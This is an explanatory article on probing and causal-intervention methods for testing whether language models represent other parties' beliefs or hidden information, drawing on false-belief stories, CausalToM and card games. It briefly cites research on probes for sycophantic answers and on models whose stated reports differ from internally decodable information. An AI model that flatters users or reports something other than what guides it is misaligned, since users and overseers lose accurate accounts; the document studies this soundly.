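# Probing and causal intervention as evidence that a language model represents what others know

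## What it means for a model to represent another party's hidden information

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a large language model computes between reading a text and writing an answer. Some test whether those numbers represent what someone else knows or believes, such as the card an opponent holds, a story character's mistaken belief, or what a user has and hasn't heard. The other party is the person whose knowledge is in question, and the hidden information is whatever that person knows or believes that isn't shared by everyone in the situation. One kind of evidence comes from training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the hidden information from the model's internal numbers. Another comes from an edit, also called a causal intervention, in which researchers change those numbers while the model runs and check whether the output changes too.

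*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses a short story in which Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. Anna has a false belief, meaning one that differs from the facts in the text. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Suppose a probe takes the model's internal numbers as input and returns "blue". This doesn't establish that the model represents what Anna believes, because the word "blue" appears in the text, and the probe could return the same answer from a bare record of which colour came up next to "believes". The probe's success also doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it answers.

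### Activations, probes and edits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of computations called layers. At each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

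Token position matters because information flows only forward through the text. At the token "blue", the model has processed the claim that Anna believes something about a cup, but not the later sentence about reality, so no activation there can mark her belief as false. The final-layer activation at the last token before the answer must contain everything the model uses to predict the next word.

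A probe is a separate, much smaller model that takes the language model's activations as input, not the text. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation, w · h + b, where h is the activation and training sets w and b. A positive result means "blue" and a negative result means "red". Researchers train the probe on many stories for which they know the right answer, then test it on new ones. The language model stays unchanged throughout.

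Steering adds a chosen direction v to an activation h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. Researchers often take v from a probe's weights. If a probe separates "Anna thinks blue" from "Anna thinks red", they can push h towards the red side and see whether the model's completion of "Anna thinks the cup is" changes to "red".

In a swap, the replacement vector comes from the model's run on a second text. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), which applies the method to questions about what others believe, describes it as replacing the vector at a given layer and token position with the vector from another run and recording how the answer changes. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue in the first story and green in the second. If the swap changes the answer about Anna from blue to green, the copied vector carried something that the answer depends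 on. Red would be a poor choice for the second story because it is the cup's real colour in the first, so a change to red could mean either that the edit changed the colour linked to Anna or that it made the model answer about the cup itself. Copying the whole vector also copies other differences between the stories, so researchers often copy only a subspace, a small set of directions within the activation.

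The effect of either kind of edit needs to be compared with that of an equally large edit in a random direction or subspace, because a large enough edit in almost any direction may change a model's answers.

### Four claims of increasing strength

"The model represents Anna's belief" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | In the story of the cup | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | A probe recovers Anna's colour from the activations better than suitable baselines do | A simple classifier that sees only the words of the text does as well on new stories |
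| The model uses it | The model's answers depend on the information that the probe reads | Removing the information changes the answers no more than a random edit of equal size |
| The model uses it as Anna's | Answers about Anna depend on it; answers about the cup, and the model's own view, do not | The same edit moves answers about Anna and answers about the cup alike |
| The model's report agrees with what it uses | What the model states about Anna's belief matches what guides its actions towards her | The stated colour and the colour that guides the action differ, or an edit changes one and leaves the other alone |

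Decodability alone is weak evidence of representation, because activations keep most of the information in the text. As Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a powerful enough probe may learn to solve the problem itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with baselines, including control tasks with scrambled labels. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes that predict whether a model acting for a user will stop to ask a question reach an AUC of about 1.0 (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). But on Qwen, a classifier that sees only the content of the prompt reaches 0.93 to 0.99. Those probes don't test for false beliefs, but a probe for Anna's colour could also score well using information that is available from the prompt alone.

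A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe didn't find the information at that layer and token. The information may be elsewhere, or in a form that a weighted sum of activations can't detect.

Edits have a similar weakness. Harding notes that back-up mechanisms in later layers can cancel an edit's effect, so an unchanged answer doesn't conclusively show that the model ignores the information. Harding also warns that an edit can push an activation so far from its usual values that the model behaves strangely. A convincing result therefore has to beat the random baseline and change the answer in the predicted direction, from blue to green rather than to nonsense.

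When people say a model keeps track of someone's beliefs, most probably mean that it uses the information as Anna's. To show this, an edit must change the model's answer about Anna without changing its answer about the cup. Steele and colleagues found that editing at the token that names the colour changed both answers about equally, which refutes the claim for that token. They traced the separation between the two answers to the point where the question comes.

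In card games, an opponent's private card is a fact about the deal, something the opponent knows, and something the model may estimate. A probe might recover the card, and an edit along the probe's direction might change the model's bet, even if the model represents only its own estimate of the card and not what the opponent knows. To distinguish an estimate of the card from a representation of the opponent's knowledge, researchers would need hands in which the opponent has misread the card or hasn't looked at it yet.

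The cup story offers nothing to compare the model's report with, because the answer to "What does Anna think?" is itself the report. A comparison needs an action that depends on her belief, such as choosing which lid to hand her, and games supply such actions. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained linear probes on three open-weight models to recover hidden variables such as an opponent's strategy or card, and also asked the models to state the same variables in words. The probes were more accurate than the stated answers in four of five tasks, so what the models report differs from what is decodable. But steering along the probes' directions had only weak effects on play, so the results don't yet show that the reports differ from what the models use. The mismatch therefore doesn't refute the fourth claim, which remains open in these games.

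### Philosophical criteria for a representation

Harding derives tests from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse. A set of activations h, one for each input to a task, represents a property Z of those inputs if the activations carry information about Z, the system uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

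The test of information is a successful probe, and the mathematics behind it is short. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the activation and H(Z | h) for what remains afterwards. The information that h bears about Z is the difference. A probe's expected loss L (its cross-entropy, a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are) can't fall below H(Z | h), so

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \geq H(Z) - L.$$

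If Anna's colour is equally likely to be blue or red, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits guarantees that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about it. A probe with a high loss does not set an upper limit on that information.

To test whether a system uses information about a property Z, Harding asks for an edit to its activations that makes probes for Z less certain while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the system was using the information. Probes stand in for the later layers because nobody knows how those layers read an activation, so the edit has to work against every plausible way of reading it. In Anna's case, the edit must spare other properties because one that removes both the colour she believes the cup to be and its real colour can't show that the model was using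 her belief. Harding allows that two properties may be so correlated that no edit shifts one without the other, and that it may then be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. A set of stories in which Anna is always right would run into this problem.

A model can correctly represent a false belief. If Anna wrongly believes the cup is blue, a model represents her belief correctly when its activations carry "blue" as her colour, and misrepresents it when they carry "red". Harding tests for misrepresentation with an edit that moves the probes' reading to the true label, which here is "blue". Suppose the model wrongly answers that Anna thinks the cup is red. If the edit changes the answer to "blue", the error came from a wrong record of her belief.

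Other philosophers dispute this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing about success and failure, and also avoids tying a general account of representation to a particular task. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing just meant carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Harding's statistical measure avoids that difficulty, because activations can carry a lot of information about Anna's colour across a thousand stories and still get one story wrong. The condition seems worth keeping for work on other people's beliefs, because it distinguishes a model that misrepresents what Anna believes from one that doesn't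 represent her beliefs at all.

Herrmann and Levinstein address the related question of when an internal state counts as the model's own belief about what is true. They propose four criteria, accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Applying these criteria to Anna's beliefs requires some changes, especially to accuracy. For the model's own beliefs, accuracy means that the decoded beliefs should be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. For Anna's, the decoded value should match what she believes, whatever colour the cup actually is.

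A probe's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it detects. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier test of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023 to tell true sentences from false ones. On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences cut accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, so the probes were not detecting truth.

Coherence requires consistent answers across rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences. Researchers can check it without knowing the right answers, but too many other properties also satisfy it. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is "sentence is believed by most Westerners", which is a fact about another party's beliefs. A probe for what the model represents as true may therefore pick up what some group of people thinks, and a probe for what Anna thinks may pick up what the model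 represents as true.

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe for Anna and cups also works for Ben and boxes. Herrmann and Levinstein present this as a pragmatic requirement. They concede some weak evidence against it in the case of truth, since Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false can differ between plain and negated statements about cities.

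Finally, it is harder to test whether a model uses its representation of a belief than whether it uses its representation of grammar. Editing the representation of a noun from singular to plural should change "is" to "are", but the effect of editing a belief depends on the model's task. A model helping Anna find her cup and a model hiding it from her would both use her belief that it is blue, but they would act in opposite ways. An experimenter therefore has to specify the task before predicting what an edit will do.

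### What "belief" means in these experiments

This literature mostly defines "belief" operationally, by how it is measured. Steele and colleagues describe their claims as operational and take no position on whether the states they edit meet the four requirements. In this sense, saying that a model represents Anna's belief means that certain edits change certain answers about Anna, which leaves open whether the model has beliefs of its own.

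Game theory defines belief more exactly, as a probability distribution over a hidden variable. Sobotka and colleagues adopt this definition but warn that it need not match belief in the philosophical sense. One of their games is a version of Kuhn poker with three players and twenty ranked cards, in which each player holds one private card. A player who has seen only their own card should give each of the other nineteen a probability of 1/19 of being in a particular opponent's hand. The player then uses Bayes' rule to update this distribution after each bet. If that opponent would make a certain bet three times as often with the 18 as with the 4, seeing the bet changes the odds of the 18 against the 4 from 1:1 to 3:1.

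In the cup story, "belief" means Anna's belief, and the question is whether the model's activations represent it. In the poker game, it means the model's own belief about the card that the opponent can see.

Sobotka and colleagues decode this distribution with linear probes trained on the true values of the hidden variables, so their "internal belief" is the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract when the model chooses an action. Under this definition, a model can have an internal belief without acting on it. In about 95% of repeated games with two actions per player, the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play.

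## Building test cases that separate the other party's information from everything else

A model that answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks may only have copied the word from the text. Steele and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut in a small model with three billion parameters (3B), the numbers a model learns in training. Their items concerned one person's belief about another's. For example, if Ben thinks the cup is blue and Anna knows it is red, the model should complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is" with "blue". The model scored 0.94 when the text contained only one colour but 0.28 when it contained both, below the 0.50 expected from picking one of the two at random. Steele and colleagues attribute the low score to a second shortcut, a tendency to answer with the cup's real colour, which the one-colour items had hidden.

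Probes can also rely on shortcuts. If the believed colour always comes last in the training stories, a probe for Anna's belief may have learned to detect which colour came last. A useful test set therefore contains items on which each shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Shortcut | Items on which it works | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a colour from the text | Only one colour appears | Put two colours in every item |
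| Repeat the last colour mentioned | The believed colour always comes last | Randomise the order of the clauses |
| Answer with the facts | The character is right | Make the character wrong |
| Answer with where the object used to be | The character always misses the move | Add versions in which the character sees the move |
| Follow public evidence that goes with the hidden information | An opponent's bet means the same in every hand | Vary how the opponent bets |

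### Controlling what a character saw

Steele and colleagues also wrote items in which the model has to infer the belief. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think the cup is blue. They randomised the order of the two painters independently of which one Carol saw, and compared accuracy between the two orders. Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), got 87% of these items right. Its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when Carol saw the second painter, so it was relying partly on the last colour in the text. Three 7B models solved the items in either order.

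Shuffling the painters still leaves two shortcuts that give the same answers, repeating the last colour and reporting the real one, because the last coat of paint is also the cup's real colour. The story of Anna's cup avoids this because it states both the believed and the real colour outright, in random order.

Base models, which have only learned to continue text, often failed the question about the cup because they repeated the last colour, so Steele and colleagues put a few solved examples before each item. The examples used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test items, so a copying rule picked up from the examples wouldn't work on the test.

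To check that inferred beliefs depend on what Carol saw, they had her see the other painter and kept the painters and colours the same. Across 200 items per model, the answer switched to the other colour in 99% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B and 99.5% on Mistral-7B. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a clause about what the character could see left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases on Qwen and 95% on Mistral. Stated and inferred beliefs therefore test different things, and a test set needs both. A probe that works only on stated beliefs may be detecting the colour next to "believes".

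However, a model could also pass the flip with a rule that finds the name after "sees" and returns the colour next to that name. In stories this simple, it is hard to say how such a rule differs from working out what Carol believes.

A further test on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rules out two cruder explanations of its answers. The text first stated a character's belief about an object's colour and then described someone repainting the object. If the character saw the repainting, 91% of answers switched to the new colour, and if she didn't, 84% kept the stated one. When the text restated her original belief after a repainting that she saw, the model always gave the stated colour. Repeating the last colour mentioned can't explain why most answers kept the stated colour when she missed the repainting, and always giving the colour she saw can't explain the answers after her belief was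 restated.

A model can also pass one kind of story and fail another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on items about one person's belief about another person's belief, but between 57% and 65% on stories in which someone moves an object. On those stories, its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 points between the two orders of mention. This gap was a clearer sign that it was guessing by position than its overall accuracy, which was still above chance.

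### Matched stories in CausalToM

Swapping activations requires pairs of stories that differ in only one chosen respect, and most existing test sets don't include them. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, cite a story from an earlier test set, BigToM, in which opening a gate releases a flood. If an experimenter changes the story so that the gate stays closed, the flood in the rest of the text no longer makes sense.

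Their own dataset, CausalToM, uses stories simple enough to still make sense after such changes. Two characters work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. The experimenters can change each character, container and drink independently, using lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states (the contents of the containers). One template doesn't mention who sees whom, while three others add sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". The right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "coffee" if he can observe Carla and "unknown" if he can't.

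The "unknown" answers are especially informative because a model that always reports the facts would answer "coffee" in both cases. Asking Bob about his own bottle is less informative, because he filled it himself and his belief matches the facts. No character in these stories believes anything false, since each either knows what a container holds or doesn't. CausalToM therefore tests whether a model separates knowledge from ignorance, while testing false belief requires items like Anna's cup.

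The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only from their own actions or from actions they can observe. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can apply this rule to a story, but not that it would have connected seeing with believing without being told.

Scores on this set depend heavily on whether a model can follow such instructions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 95% without visibility sentences and 92% with them. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 28% and 6%, although its answers almost perfectly followed the change in what Carol saw in Steele and colleagues' items. The instruction-tuned version scored 95% and 72%. The low base scores probably reflect the prompt format and the "unknown" option more than the model's ability to track what people see. For their editing experiments, Prakash and colleagues used only samples that the model answered correctly, so the results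 describe only how a model succeeds.

The pairs can also separate explanations that predict different answers. Suppose the first story is the one above, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. If an activation swapped in from the second story carries the drink itself, the answer to the first story should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it carries only the position of the right drink in the text (first instead of second), the answer should become "beer", which is wrong in both stories. If the second story had only replaced coffee with tea and kept the order, the answer would stay "coffee" whether the activation carried only the position or nothing relevant.

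### Altered stories and true beliefs

The worry about shortcuts became prominent in 2023, after Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved classic false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of".

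Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered the story so that Sam no longer had any reason to believe the bag held chocolate. The model's probability for "chocolate" was still 95% when the bag was transparent plastic, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

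In another task, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves it to a box. Ullman asked GPT-3.5 where Mark thinks the cat is. The model assigned a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. One would expect this answer from a model that has learned that people in such stories look in the original location.

Small changes in wording mattered too. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, instead of what she believes, at the end of the transparent-bag text, it favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" there as well, which Ullman traced to an extra space in the prompt.

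Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred products of small numbers right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. This seems right as an objection to the claim that a model can reason about beliefs in general. It has less force against a narrower claim, such as the claim that certain activations represent what a character believes in stories where the text states who saw what.

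A model can also fail before it reasons about beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-container task step by step. They concluded that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is inside. Such a model might track beliefs well and still be wrong about what Sam knows. A probe might then correctly read "chocolate" from its activations but be marked wrong because that isn't the correct answer for the story. Including a question about what the character can see helps researchers distinguish this error from a failure to track beliefs.

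Ullman's results are for one model from early 2023. The later models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors on Steele and colleagues' items about the two painters. Ullman had expected that later models might pass such tests, and declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories because developers could train models on its output.

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger sample of 41 open-weight models on twelve scenarios with sixteen versions each. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he is there. The versions also vary which place the text mentions first, which it mentions most recently, and whether the final sentence is about what David thinks or where he looks. For each version, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the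 two places.

Because of this balance, a model would score exactly 50% if it always answered with the fridge (the true location), always with the garage, or always with the place mentioned last. The 41 models averaged 56.4%, not far above these shortcuts. The best scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Fourteen models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about eight percentage points more accuracy. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models separately, and all seven responded to what the character had seen. They left out closed models, which they thought might do better, so these scores aren't an upper limit for current systems.

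The results on Trott and colleagues' stories look weaker than those of Steele and colleagues, whose 7B models solved the painting items. One likely reason is that the painting items name the painter Carol sees, while Trott and colleagues' stories require the model to infer from David's absence that he missed the move. A probe or edit that works on the first kind of story needs a separate test on the second.

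Trott and colleagues also found that both models and people were more likely to choose the old location after "thinks" than after "looks for". "Thinks" seems to suggest that the belief is false. If a test set used "thinks" for every false belief and "looks for" for every true one, part of any difference in results between the two kinds of case would come from the verb.

### Hidden cards and the limit set by public evidence

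These stories contain enough information to work out what the character believes, but the text of a card game usually doesn't reveal the opponent's card. One prompt from Sobotka and colleagues describes the rules of their twenty-card poker game and the betting so far, then asks which card Player 0 most likely holds. At best, a model can represent the probability distribution over cards that the evidence supports, so this distribution is the right target for a test.

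The original version of Kuhn poker is small enough to work this out by hand. It has two players and three cards, a king, a queen and a jack, and the undealt card stays face down. Suppose you hold the queen and check, meaning that you decline to bet. Your opponent now bets with every king and with one jack in three, and otherwise checks. (These are the optimal frequencies for the second player.) Before the opponent acts, the king and the jack are equally likely. After a bet, Bayes' rule gives

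$$P(\text{king} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

After a check the probability of a king is 0, because the opponent would have bet it. The best strategy for guessing is to say "king" after a bet and "jack" after a check. The opponent bets in two thirds of these hands, so the best possible accuracy is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 83.3\%.$$

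No probe can beat this limit in the long run, because the model computes its activations from a text that contains only your card, the rules and the betting. You start with one bit of uncertainty about the opponent's card, and on average 0.54 bits remain after the opponent acts, so the activations can carry at most 0.46 bits about that card.

A probe that scores 95% on this game therefore signals a leak in the data, provided the sample is large enough to rule out luck. On 20 test hands, even the best guesser gets 19 or more right about 13% of the time. On 1,000 hands, 95% is about ten standard errors above the ceiling.

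The text may include the end of the hand, when the players show their cards, or the hands may come in a predictable order. Information also commonly leaks when decisions from one game land in both the training and the test data, because the probe can then identify the game and output its cards. *IRumAI*, a study of an agent trained to play Indian rummy, prevented this by splitting the data by game. If none of these applies, the opponent may not be betting as the experimenter assumed, which would make the calculated ceiling wrong.

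The rummy study also shows how easily a baseline can leave out public evidence. *IRumAI* (2026) trained a probe to predict the opponent's hand from the agent's activations, and compared it with a baseline that spreads probability evenly over all cards the agent hasn't seen. The probe's thirteen highest-ranked cards included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, 9.9 percentage points more than the baseline. *IRumAI* describes this as going beyond what public information can determine. But the opponent's draws and discards are public too, and the baseline ignores what they reveal about the rest of the hand. In the three-card game, the equivalent baseline would give the king a probability of one half whatever the opponent did, and a probe could beat it just by detecting the word "bet".

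Scoring against the true card also hides how certain the model is. "King" is the best answer after a bet whether its probability is 51% or 75%, so a single-card answer can't distinguish the two. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which studies a model trained on poker, uses one type of probe for fixed facts such as the rank of a hand, and another for continuous quantities such as equity, the share of the pot that a hand wins on average.

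Even a probe that reaches 83.3% in the three-card game may have found only a record of whether the opponent bet. To rule this out, an experimenter can add a second opponent who bets with every jack and with one king in three, and describe each opponent's habits in the text. If the second opponent bets, the chance that they hold the king is 1/4. If they check, they certainly hold it. When both opponents are equally common, the word "bet" by itself implies a one-half chance of a king, while the best possible accuracy remains 83.3%. A linear probe with only separate records of who the opponent is and what they did could reach at most 66.7%, because the right guess depends on the combination. A higher score would mean that the model had already combined the two.

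## Training a probe and judging what its accuracy shows

To train a probe, researchers first choose which token and layer it will read. Sobotka and colleagues probed the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They used middle layers, where earlier work had found most of the information about meaning. But a middle layer can lack information that later layers bring in from earlier tokens. In the cup story, the probe should read a token after the question, because Steele and colleagues found that the answers about Anna and about the cup separate there.

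The choice matters even more if the model reasons in writing before it answers. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a classifier given only the input text with probes for a model's decision about whether to intervene. The probes did modestly better than the classifier before the reasoning and much better after it. For the later comparison, a fair classifier's input would also include the reasoning, since the model may have written its decision there.

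The usual probe is a logistic regression. Let z be 1 if Anna believes the cup is blue and 0 if she believes it is red. The probe turns its weighted sum of the activation into a probability,

$$p(z=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and training looks for the w and b that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[z_i \log p_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

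where p_i is the probability of "blue" in story i. The sum is the cross-entropy loss. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. For a card with twenty possible values, the probe computes twenty weighted sums and converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

The penalty matters because an activation often contains thousands of numbers. If each activation has at least as many numbers as there are training stories, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even when the labels are random. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 2,048 numbers per activation but only 784 items, so it first reduced each activation to its coordinates along the 16 directions in which the activations varied most.

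A probe's score on its own training stories is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and the test stories must not be near-copies of them. This is why the rummy study split its data by game. Likewise, two versions of Anna's story that differ only in the order of the clauses should both go in the training set or both in the test set. Keeping some names, objects and sentence patterns out of the training set entirely is stricter, and it also tests whether the probe works beyond the template it learned from.

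The layer and λ also have to be chosen without using the test cases. Suppose none of a model's 80 layers carries any information about Anna's colour. If their scores on 200 test stories varied independently around 50%, the best layer would still score nearly 59% on average. Neighbouring layers tend to score alike, so the best score is inflated by less than this in practice, but it is still inflated. *Why2Speak* avoids this by selecting the layer using only the training data. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about who wrote a text, compares models at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way through each network.

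### What each baseline rules out

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions with several baselines. The probe reaches 63.6% accuracy on held-out texts, against 10.0% for guessing and 10.6% for the same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels. But a classifier given only the words reaches 54.6%, only 9 points less than the probe, and a probe on the initial token vectors, before any layer has processed them, reaches 54.5%.

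Shuffling the training labels breaks every connection between the labels and the stories. If the probe still beats chance on the test set, something is wrong with the evaluation, such as an unbalanced test set or a leak. A low score with shuffled labels doesn't rule out shortcuts in the wording, because shuffling also breaks the link between the wording and the labels.

To rule out such shortcuts, researchers train the same kind of classifier on the raw text. They often use TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for sycophantic answers came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the activation probe on Gemma-3-12B. Most of that probe's success could therefore come from the wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats a probe as evidence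 of internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

Requiring a probe to beat a text baseline is too weak a test for false beliefs if the baseline only counts words. "Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red" and "Anna believes the cup is red, but it is blue" contain exactly the same words, so a word-counting classifier can't distinguish them. A probe that only detects which colour follows "believes" would beat that classifier by a wide margin. A useful text baseline for these stories must use word order.

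Sobotka and colleagues built a baseline of this more demanding kind for repeated games in which two players choose between actions A and B. They gave a linear predictor the payoffs, the full history of moves and, where relevant, the two strategies the opponent might be following, and compared it with their probe on Llama 3.1 70B. The predictor did almost as well as the probe at identifying the opponent's overall strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. But it stayed at chance when identifying which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did well. Identifying the type requires combining the moves with the descriptions, which a weighted sum of the raw observations can't do, so some of the combining must have happened in the model, before the probe. The researchers didn't run this baseline for the hidden cards in their poker game.

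A network may also combine its inputs without having learned to do so. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes studies that trained probes on randomised versions of the model and still recovered a good deal of information. If a probe does as well on an untrained copy as on the trained model, training didn't produce the information the probe finds.

In games, the text baseline is a predictor that uses only what the player can see: the rules, the player's own cards and the public moves. An ideal predictor of this kind sets the accuracy ceiling, and a probe that comes close to it recovers most of what anyone could infer. Leaving out some of the public moves makes the predictor too easy to beat, as with the rummy baseline.

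### Probes that work out the answer themselves

In the card game with two kinds of opponent, a linear probe given separate records of who the opponent is and whether they bet can reach at most 66.7% accuracy. A small neural network trained as a probe on the same two records can combine them and reach 83.3%, the best possible score. That score doesn't show that the language model inferred the likely card, because the network can infer it from the two records.

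Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task. They designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech with one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tag 17. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

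| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by a tenth of a point on the real task but by over twenty points at memorising random tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher because the word's identity is easier to read from it.

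Belinkov notes that these control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A belief is a property of a whole story, so it needs a different kind of control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes one that could serve as a template. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will help that run succeed. Copying activations from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. The control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the activations and success. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on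 Qwen2.5 7B.

For the cup stories, the equivalent would be to shuffle Anna's beliefs among stories that end with the same colour. If her belief matches the last colour in 80% of the stories, a probe can still get 80% of the shuffled labels right by predicting the last colour. Only accuracy above 80% would suggest that the probe trained on the real labels detects more than the last colour.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one tag, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection matters for beliefs because a probe could be bad at memorising arbitrary labels and still be good at combining two records.

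Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that reflects how hard the labels are to learn from the activations, as well as how accurate the probe becomes. A sender transmits the correct labels in batches to a receiver who already has the activations. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch. A probe that becomes accurate only after many examples shortens the message very little, because the early batches take almost as many bits as they would without it. Sobotka and colleagues applied this measure to probes for the opponent's type. At the best layer, the activations shortened the message by a factor of 1.85 for Llama 3.1 70B, 1.82 for Qwen3 32B and 1.20 for gpt-oss-20B, where 1.0 means no shortening. These results make it less likely that the probes learned the inference from scratch,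 though they don't exclude it.

Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be, partly because they want to know different things. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations carry. Sobotka and colleagues keep their probes linear because they want to know what the model has already computed. They add that each part of a transformer reads the activations through weighted sums, apart from a rescaling step, so information can affect the final choice only if a weighted sum can extract it. This argument is strongest at the last layer. If a linear probe fails at an earlier layer, the model may still use the information, because later layers can combine pieces that are stored separately.

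### Information that is decodable but unused

If a linear probe beats a good text baseline and an untrained copy of the model, the information is decodable, and the trained model's computation probably helped make it so. Belinkov's review is the classic explanation of why this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe after the model, and they score it without reference to the model's own task.

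In one experiment covered by the review, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the models' activations, which shows that a probe can find information a model doesn't need for its task. By analogy, a probe might recover Anna's belief from a model trained only to answer questions about the cup's real colour.

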